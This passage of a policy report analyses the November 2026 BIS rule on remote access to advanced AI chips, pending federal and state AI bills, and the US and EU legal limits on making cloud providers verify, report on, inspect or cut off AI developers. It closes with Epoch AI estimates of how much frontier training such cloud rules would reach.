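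The bill would give BIS a new power and let it decide how to use it, so cloud providers would not know which customers to check or refuse until BIS wrote rules. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) still advised companies to prepare for closer checks on foreign customers and for documenting individual transactions.

To become law, the bill must also pass the Senate and be signed by the president. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons have sponsored a Senate version, which the Senate does not appear to have passed. BIS wrote its November rule so that it doesn't depend on the bill.

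### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still applies to the chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

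The rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so it can cover a data centre in Norway with a Chinese tenant. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed nations, which would make it much narrower. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

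"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across the chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). A B200's is 36,000 at either 16 or 8 bits, so the choice of precision affects TPP less than it affects a plain count of operations.

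The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. That is low by the standards of frontier training. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26. AWS's largest self-service reservation, at 2,048 chips, would exceed the threshold by a wide margin if the chips were H100s. BIS says that it wants to control computing power that can train or run advanced models, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.)

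According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a customer's combined total across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would be over the limit. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest. Foreign-made servers containing the American chips are also covered, because the rule drops the usual allowance for products with only a small share of American parts.

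Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller threat. Some Chinese internet companies run recommenders and also develop language models, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what a customer was using its chips for as well as who the customer was.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So Amazon or Microsoft could keep equipping its own data centres in Malaysia without this licence. The exemption doesn't cover the control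 on remote access, so either company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount there to a Chinese customer.

The new control also seems to leave a Chinese company free to rent chips inside the United States, unless another restriction applies to that company. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centres, and a chip that a manufacturer sells to a data centre in Virginia is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would address this case. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to cover access to computing hosted in the United States, among other things.

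The rule contains much of what proposals for safety regulation would need. It sets a threshold in units of compute, requires operators to look into who owns their customers, and limits what operators without a licence can rent to them. But it applies these requirements based on a customer's nationality, so it covers a Chinese company training a harmless model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and not an American company training a dangerous one on 100,000.

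Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step that closed a loophole China had used for years. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the measure might help the department answer its critics. The rule has the same legal force whoever wrote it, but operators may reasonably wonder which part of the government will interpret it.

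### Chips already installed and contracts already signed

The rule covers chips that were in place before it existed. An operator that imported chips for permitted customers needs a licence for the change of use if it later starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. This requirement applies to whichever company has the chips by then, even if it took no part in the original export.

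Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have a 90-day transition period, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS says that those that don't will "face future export restrictions", but it does not threaten to take back the chips they already have. Because the penalty affects future purchases, an operator that is still expanding or will soon need newer hardware should lose more by ignoring the deadline than one content with the machines it has.

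Contracts get less protection than services already running. BIS's summary lists no exemption for agreements signed before the rule. The 90-day transition covers only those already providing the service, so a data centre that had promised chips to a Chinese customer but hadn't begun to supply them by 19 November apparently can't use it. The data centre would need a licence before going above the threshold, regardless of its contract. Shipments already on their way get 30 days, subject to conditions.

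BIS had been more patient six months earlier. On 31 May 2026 it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that exporters had been asking whether that requirement had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. But the guidance let data centres keep using chips they had already installed, until further notice. Although the guidance concerned sales to Chinese-owned companies and the November rule concerns renting to them, an operator who took the guidance as a sign of how BIS would treat existing equipment had about six months before the November rule set a deadline.

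Lawyers' most serious objection is to how the rule treats past conduct. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. When the operators signed their contracts, BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported their position. If BIS now decides that some of the arrangements were already unlawful, the operators could face penalties for past conduct as well as the cost of changing those arrangements. The firm advises companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, particularly about the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

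The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect first and BIS will consider changes afterwards. Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline for existing services. An operator with Chinese customers will therefore probably have to apply for a licence, or start moving those customers out, before it knows whether BIS will change the threshold.

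## Can the law make a cloud provider enforce safety conditions on its customers?

A safety rule, unlike BIS's November rule, would have to cover American developers. No US law yet requires cloud providers to check these developers or refuse them service on safety grounds. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill with duties for companies that run very large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and the European Union have adopted put their duties on developers. A legislature adding cloud providers would have to deal with privacy law and, in the United States, with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches.

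### California's clause on computing clusters

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would mainly have regulated developers. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Lower thresholds applied to further training of a model already covered.

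Under one section, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the machines would have had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Each time the customer used that much computing power again, the operator would have had to validate the details and repeat the assessment. It would also have had to log when and from which internet addresses the customer connected, keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. And it would have had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

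A committee of the California State Assembly called these "know your customer" requirements. Unlike the rule the Commerce Department proposed the same year, they covered American as well as foreign customers.

The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but didn't specify when they had to do so. Operators didn't have to refuse a developer that had no safety protocol, or warn the state that a large run was about to start. They also faced small penalties, of at most $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, a maximum of more than $10 million even for the cheapest new model the bill covered.

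The definition of a cluster also left a gap. It covered only machines with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. At 34% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in about 34 days. A cluster half as fast would take about 68 days, still a practical length for a training run, but its operator would have had no duties.

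Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His message mentioned the companies that provide computing power only when summarising what the bill would do. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection was directed at the cluster clause, but the first applies especially to it, because a cloud provider can measure very little besides how much a customer computes. Its records would therefore do little to identify dangerous models if size is a poor guide to danger.

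### Why the laws that passed regulate developers

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the duties on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes the same approach and also puts no duty on suppliers of computing power.

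The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A cloud provider that only rents out machines isn't a provider under the act. For the largest models, the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure".

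A developer that rents its machines needs its cloud provider's help to meet that last requirement. SB 53 has a similar effect because it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Both laws therefore influence what developers demand in their cloud contracts. If the cloud provider falls short, though, the regulator's claim under these laws is against the developer.

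There are good reasons to regulate developers first. They choose the training data, run the safety tests and can change a model that fails them, and a cloud provider can learn almost nothing about this from its instruments. A duty on developers also applies wherever they train their models, including on their own machines, and raises fewer privacy problems because developers report on themselves.

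Its weakness is that regulators depend on what developers report. Heim and colleagues warned that self-reports may become less reliable as companies gain more from concealing results, and that governments had not developed practical ways to catch violations, such as spot checks. If a developer did not disclose a run above 10^26 operations, neither state law would require its cloud provider to report it. Billing records could help fill that gap cheaply because the thresholds are set in operations, which a provider can estimate. This is a good reason to require cloud providers to keep and share a few records about large customers, but a much weaker reason to make them judge whether a model is safe.

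### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would also regulate developers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish safety information and report serious incidents. If they had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million, they would need a published risk framework and an annual audit. The largest, with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, would need continuing assessment by an independent organisation that the Commerce Department licenses. Obernolte's office says the spending test is meant to spare smaller companies.

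None of the bill's nine sections gives cloud providers or data centres a duty of their own, but the section on emergencies might still apply to them. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and anyone else who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. Each day of a violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

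Whether a cloud provider acts in concert with its customer is uncertain. Federal courts use similar wording to decide whom an injunction binds and have reached different results for internet companies. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), an appeals court declined to bind a website operator that had simply left defamatory posts online. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal judge in New York held that an order against a pirate music site also bound CloudFlare, whose services helped users reach it. A provider that knowingly kept 17,000 chips running for a suspended training run would look more like CloudFlare than like the website operator.

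The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, who could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model without being on it. A cloud provider could check the register in minutes before renting out a very large cluster, but the bill doesn't require it to. The fine for operating unregistered would be $10,000 a day. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company of that size, but losing access to its machines would.

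The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had made no further progress by early September, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

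*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill of the same name, describes a far more sweeping proposal. The bill would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The summary lists no specific duty for cloud providers, but the penalties apply to "any person or entity" that tries to get around the ban or the pause. They include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty for companies. A cloud provider that knowingly supplied a forbidden project would have reason to worry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that the bill faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

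Other bills do place duties on infrastructure. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 and which went to committee, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would not restrict existing customers. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have had a new federal office write customer-identification standards for clouds and collect reports from data centres with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second. The office could also have prohibited the release of a dangerous model. The customer checks would have covered only foreigners, and the bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

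### Could a state still act alone?

Federal lawmakers and President Trump have tried to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

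The FRONTIER Act has narrower wording and no time limit. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law the act targets.

A state law requiring cloud providers to identify customers and keep records would probably survive, because it would regulate the providers as suppliers of machines. A state law requiring them to refuse any developer without a safety audit probably would not survive, because it would in effect require the developer to obtain the audit, and the bill specifically covers certification as a condition of training a model.

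### What a provider may hand to the government

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law of 1986, applies to companies that offer the public storage or "computer processing services" over a network, a description that fits cloud providers well. It forbids them to give a customer's records to a government body, with the main exceptions being the customer's consent, legal process such as a subpoena, and an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

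The legal process the government needs depends on the type of record. An agency with a subpoena can obtain a customer's name, address, means of payment, length and type of service, and connection times, which cover most of what SB 1047 would have required operators to collect. To get other usage records, the government generally needs a court order, which a judge may grant only if the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. Readings of chip utilisation and network traffic probably belong in this group, but a safety regulator's routine checks are not criminal investigations. For the customer's content, the government in practice needs a warrant.

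A standing duty to report every large training run to a regulator fits none of these exceptions. Congress could add an exception for it. A state can't amend a federal law, but it could require large developers to consent to the disclosure as part of their own safety duties. This should be workable when a provider has only a few such customers and negotiates a separate contract with each.

The act also lets a provider give usage records, though not content, to someone outside government without the exception required for disclosure to the government. The FRONTIER Act's independent assessors could therefore ask a cloud provider to confirm how much compute a developer had used. But if an assessor only passed the records on to the regulator, a court might treat the arrangement as an evasion of that restriction.

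### Keeping records and opening them to inspectors

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a law that made banks record their customers' identities, keep copies of cheques and report large cash transactions. It upheld the record keeping by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a bank doesn't carry out a search by keeping a record, and that the government would still need legal process to see it. The Court also upheld the reporting requirement, but it didn't rule on the merits of the depositors' challenge because none had shown they had made a transaction the bank would have to report.

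The Court stressed that banks were parties to the transactions they recorded. A cloud provider is likewise a party to the rental of its chips, so a duty to record who rented how many, and for how long, is close to what the Court approved. But the provider is not a party to what the customer computes. Two justices in the majority also warned that significantly extending the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

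Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a customer generally has no Fourth Amendment claim over records that belong to the bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that principle for phone-location records because they reveal so much about a person's life. Records of a company's chip-hours reveal much less about anyone's private life, though they may be commercially sensitive.

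In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. Owners who refused could be jailed for up to six months, and the Court objected that they had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before facing a penalty. An administrative subpoena that the owner could contest would have been enough. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the registers.

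The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Cloud computing has no comparable history of government supervision, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the exception. SB 1047's duty to hand over records "upon request" might have had the same flaw as the hotel ordinance. A court could perhaps have saved it by letting an operator contest a request before any penalty applied. A future bill could avoid the doubt by adding one sentence that provides for this review.

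Automatic reporting requirements fall somewhere between the two cases. In January 2019 a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City ordinance that would have made Airbnb and a rival hand over monthly data on nearly all their hosts in the city. He found that collecting so much data without suspecting any particular host probably violated the platforms' Fourth Amendment rights. A duty to report all cloud customers would invite the same objection, but a duty to report only the few that rent enough chips for a frontier training run would be closer to the requirement to report large cash transactions in *Shultz*.

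### Searching what the customer runs

If a law made a provider inspect its customers' code, training data or model weights for signs of danger, the provider would have to open material that customers store on rented machines and usually regard as trade secrets. This goes further than recording its own business. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though a service provider holds them. A developer would have a strong argument that the same applies to its files.

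Having a private company do the searching would not do much to avoid the Fourth Amendment, because a company that the government compels to search can count as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

Heim and colleagues cite laws on child sexual abuse images as a precedent in which compute providers must detect and report illegal content. US federal law is narrower, because it requires a provider to report such material when it knows of it but expressly does not require it to search. Courts have often relied on this to let prosecutors use what a provider found, reasoning that a provider that searches voluntarily is not the government's agent. Prosecutors could not make that argument if the law compelled providers to search for dangerous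 models.

The government could still argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is a special need beyond ordinary law enforcement, as railway safety was in *Skinner*, where the Court upheld the drug tests without individual warrants. A court might accept this, but the railways tested workers after serious accidents or rule violations, whereas a scan of every large customer's files would begin without any incident. The government would also have to explain why it couldn't get the information less intrusively, for instance by requiring the developer to test the model and report the results.

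Workload classification raises a less serious legal question, because the provider measures power and traffic on equipment it owns and doesn't read the customer's files. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) offers some support. The Supreme Court held in that case that it wasn't a search when a phone company, at the request of the police, recorded the numbers a suspect dialled. But no court appears to have considered chip telemetry, and better classifiers will reveal more about a customer's work from the same readings. A law that allowed the readings to be used only to distinguish large training runs from other jobs would be easier to defend than one that let the regulator draw any conclusion the data supported.

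### Ordering a provider to cut off a customer

Private contracts already let a provider suspend a customer in some circumstances, but a regulator needs its own legal power to compel suspension. The 2021 executive order on cloud customers uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' accounts. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, noted that legal scholars had worried that heavy use of the Act would provoke a court challenge and weaken the sanctions system that also depends on it. The Act also deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property, so it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model on American machines.

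Congress would therefore have to create the power, and the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act shows what it might look like. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. It could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. A first order would expire after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. These safeguards would help the power survive a claim that the government had taken away a company's business without due process.

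The same section would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so an official apparently could not avoid the hearing by ordering the cloud provider to switch off the machines under another law.

Developers might also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech. Requiring a company to get a licence before training a model could therefore look like advance censorship. The government would answer that it was regulating a hazardous activity, regardless of what the model expressed. That answer would be stronger for a rule about security or testing than for one about the opinions in a model's output.

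A provider that cuts off a customer's machines in the middle of a run may be sued for breach of contract. Federal law protects banks from liability when they report suspicious transactions. SB 1047 gave cluster operators no such protection, and the FRONTIER Act gives immunity to its licensed assessors but not to cloud providers. A legislature that wants providers to act quickly against their largest customers would need to add such protection.

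### Limits in European law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which treats cloud computing as a hosting service, forbids governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor what customers store or to look for illegal activity. A specific duty concerning a few very large customers would be easier to reconcile with the act. EU legislators could amend the act, but it would still have to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Charter to strike down a law that made telecoms companies retain data on practically all their users. Most of a cloud provider's records about an AI developer concern a company rather than individuals, so data-protection law would affect them less, apart from details such as employees' names and login addresses.

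European law could also obstruct an American reporting duty. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to stop foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. Allison and Triolo reported that French AI experts had warned President Macron that the American plans for customer checks could put privacy and trade secrets at risk. They suggested that developers report to their own governments, which could then share selected information, while cloud companies would confirm only that the developers had reported.

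### What each duty would need

In the United States, the legal difficulty depends more on how a duty is written than on whether it falls on a cloud provider.

| Duty on the provider | What it would need | Constitutional doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Identify large customers, record their usage, be able to shut them down | Ordinary state or federal legislation | Low |
| Report training runs above a threshold | A new exception to the Stored Communications Act, or customers' consent | Low if few customers qualify, higher for bulk reports |
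| Open records to inspectors | Legislation that allows a review before any penalty | Low with the review, serious without it |
| Classify workloads from power and traffic | Legislation limiting the purpose and use of the data | Untested |
| Cut off an American customer on a regulator's order | A new federal power, with a hearing and protection from lawsuits | Moderate |
| Search customers' code, data or weights | A warrant, or a court's acceptance of a special safety need | Serious |

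A legislature could combine the easier duties into a safety condition. It could require developers to register and have their models tested, and require cloud providers to check the register before renting out enough chips for a frontier training run. The provider would look up the customer's name and count the chips, which it can do without opening the customer's files. Congress would be better placed than a state legislature to pass such a law, because it can write the exception to the Stored Communications Act and because federal law could override a state's version.

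## How much frontier training would rules on clouds reach?

A rule requiring cloud providers to check a register before renting out a very large cluster would affect only developers that rent one. It would not affect Google, for example, which trains its models on its own machines. The rule's reach therefore depends on who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. The most detailed public estimates of both come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development.

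### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and machines they rent abroad.

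Chip makers don't publish full lists of their customers, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from the maker's revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements, financial reports and analysts' research. Chips it can't assign go into an "Other" category. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six.

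Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its ownership figures don't show how much capacity is for rent, and there appears to be no published worldwide figure. Google's finance chief has said about half of the company's AI computing went to Google Cloud in 2025, but that half also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. If those models used 35% of that half, as Epoch AI roughly guesses, outside customers had about a third of Google's total. Oracle rents out most of its chips, while Meta had no cloud business.

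### Where the leading developers train

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated that five leading developers were using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference.

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it starts from an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. It is consistent, though, with the roughly 470,000 H100-equivalents that Amazon had installed for Anthropic on one campus in Indiana. Google DeepMind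 could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, since Google doesn't say how it divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

The table combines these estimates with what Epoch AI and Forlini report about suppliers in 2026.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Own or parent company's machines | Rented from hyperscalers | Rented from specialised clouds and others |
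|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Almost none | Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon | CoreWeave, TensorWave (contract signed) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | Nearly all | None known | Google has a deal with SpaceX from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | Almost none | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | SpaceX, CoreWeave |
| Meta | 1.0 | Most | Google, Oracle | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.6 | Most | Oracle, at least in 2024 | None known |
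| Microsoft's own lab | No estimate | Presumably most | None known | Microsoft rents from neoclouds, mainly to supply its customers |
| Amazon's own lab | No estimate | Presumably nearly all | None known | None known |
| Alibaba | No estimate | Presumably most, as it runs a large cloud | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table lists suppliers, but companies rarely say which machines they used for a particular model. One exception is SpaceX's stock-market filing of May 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), which says that xAI was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, a SpaceX site near Memphis, and that SpaceX was renting capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 to Anthropic.

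Epoch AI estimates only the national total for the Chinese developers. Most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China, but nobody outside these companies seems to know how much computing they rent elsewhere.

### Rentals only, or in-house use as well?

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 48% of the five developers' total, and rented nearly all of it. Adding Epoch AI's rough figures for what Meta and xAI rented brings the rented share to about 50%. If Google DeepMind's computing power was at the top of its estimated range, OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the total would fall to 41%, and if it was at the bottom, their share would rise to 53%. So a rule limited to rentals between separate companies would cover about half of the five developers' computing power. The rule might cover a different share of their training, because each company divides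 its machines differently between training and inference.

The split between companies would be much sharper. Such a rule would cover every large training run at OpenAI and Anthropic, but none that Google or xAI ran on their own machines. At Colossus 2, SpaceX would have to check what Anthropic was doing but could ignore xAI's work on the same campus. OpenAI and Anthropic could fairly complain that they were checked under the law while rivals that were also their suppliers were exempt.

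If the rule also covered in-house use, it would reach the other half, plus whatever Microsoft's and Amazon's labs train. It would then cover practically all frontier training by American companies.

The rules would not reach operators in China, which have 5% of the world's chips, equivalent to about a million H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 38,000 H100s for 90 days, so in principle these chips could carry out some 26 such runs at once. In practice they belong to many companies and are in use for other work, but even a small share of the world's chips can be more than enough to train a frontier model.

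Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still rented most of their capacity in 2026. Both continue to sign cloud contracts. In November the specialised cloud TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). But in August OpenAI had leased a whole 10-gigawatt campus, more than five times the total capacity it was using at the end of 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Anthropic Direct is a step in the same direction. A developer that puts its own chips in a leased building has no cloud provider, so a rule about renting out computing power no longer applies. A law that covers only rentals could therefore lose part of the half it now reaches within a few years.

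### What a training threshold misses

A law has to specify which computing work it covers, as well as which data centres. Current laws go by the number of operations used to train a model. This made sense when a bigger training run was the main way to get a more capable model, but developers now have several other ways.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as part of a training run. Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss thresholds often mean only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a company experiments at various sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Each of these jobs can be below the threshold even if together they use more computing power than the final run. Training also continues after a model is released. If one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company trains it further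 with 3 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but neither company's cloud provider has recorded a run of that size. A law can add the two together, as California's SB 53 does, but the second provider would have to ask where the model came from.

As training methods become more efficient, models below the threshold can become more capable. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years, and a company that reproduced it then would have no obligations to the regulator.

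Developers can also improve a model without training it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three sources. The first is more computing at inference. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The second is the software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. The third is a resource the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data. The size of this gain is mostly guesswork because outsiders can't test it.

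Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are probably the largest gap in the reach of cloud rules. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about four months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai led the open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, run it on any suitable machines and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. A cloud rule could apply to the company's original training if that happened at a covered provider, but a safety condition on that training would come too late once the weights were public.

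Few of the critics want to abandon thresholds. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to supplement rules for models with others, including rules for clouds, and Ansari considers a threshold a useful first screen. Both positions seem reasonable. The first developer to reach a new ability usually does so with an unusually large training run, so a threshold is good at catching that developer, though much worse at catching developers who reach the same ability later.

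### Would it help to oversee inference?

Inference needs data centres too. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so it was using roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve around a billion users. No company could hide an operation of that size. The providers that supply training clusters also supply these machines, and Ansari argues that duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle apply to inference as well.

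Cloud providers are sometimes more directly involved in inference than in training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. A provider that runs such a service can refuse individual users.

Most inference is harder to oversee, though. A frontier training run is one long job for one large customer, while inference consists of huge numbers of short requests, many of which programs send automatically. The requests don't need to run together, so a customer can spread them over many accounts, providers and days with little loss. Responsibility is also divided. One company may have trained the model, a second adapted it and a third put it in a product, while the person misusing it is a customer of the third. The cloud provider might have a contract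 with only one of them.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to rules on running models than to rules on training them, because a record of what people ask a chatbot reveals a lot about them.

Harmful use may also require little computing power. One machine with eight chips can run many open-weight models, while reaching even BIS's low November threshold takes about 95 such machines filled with H100s. Compressed models can run on people's own hardware, without a cloud provider.

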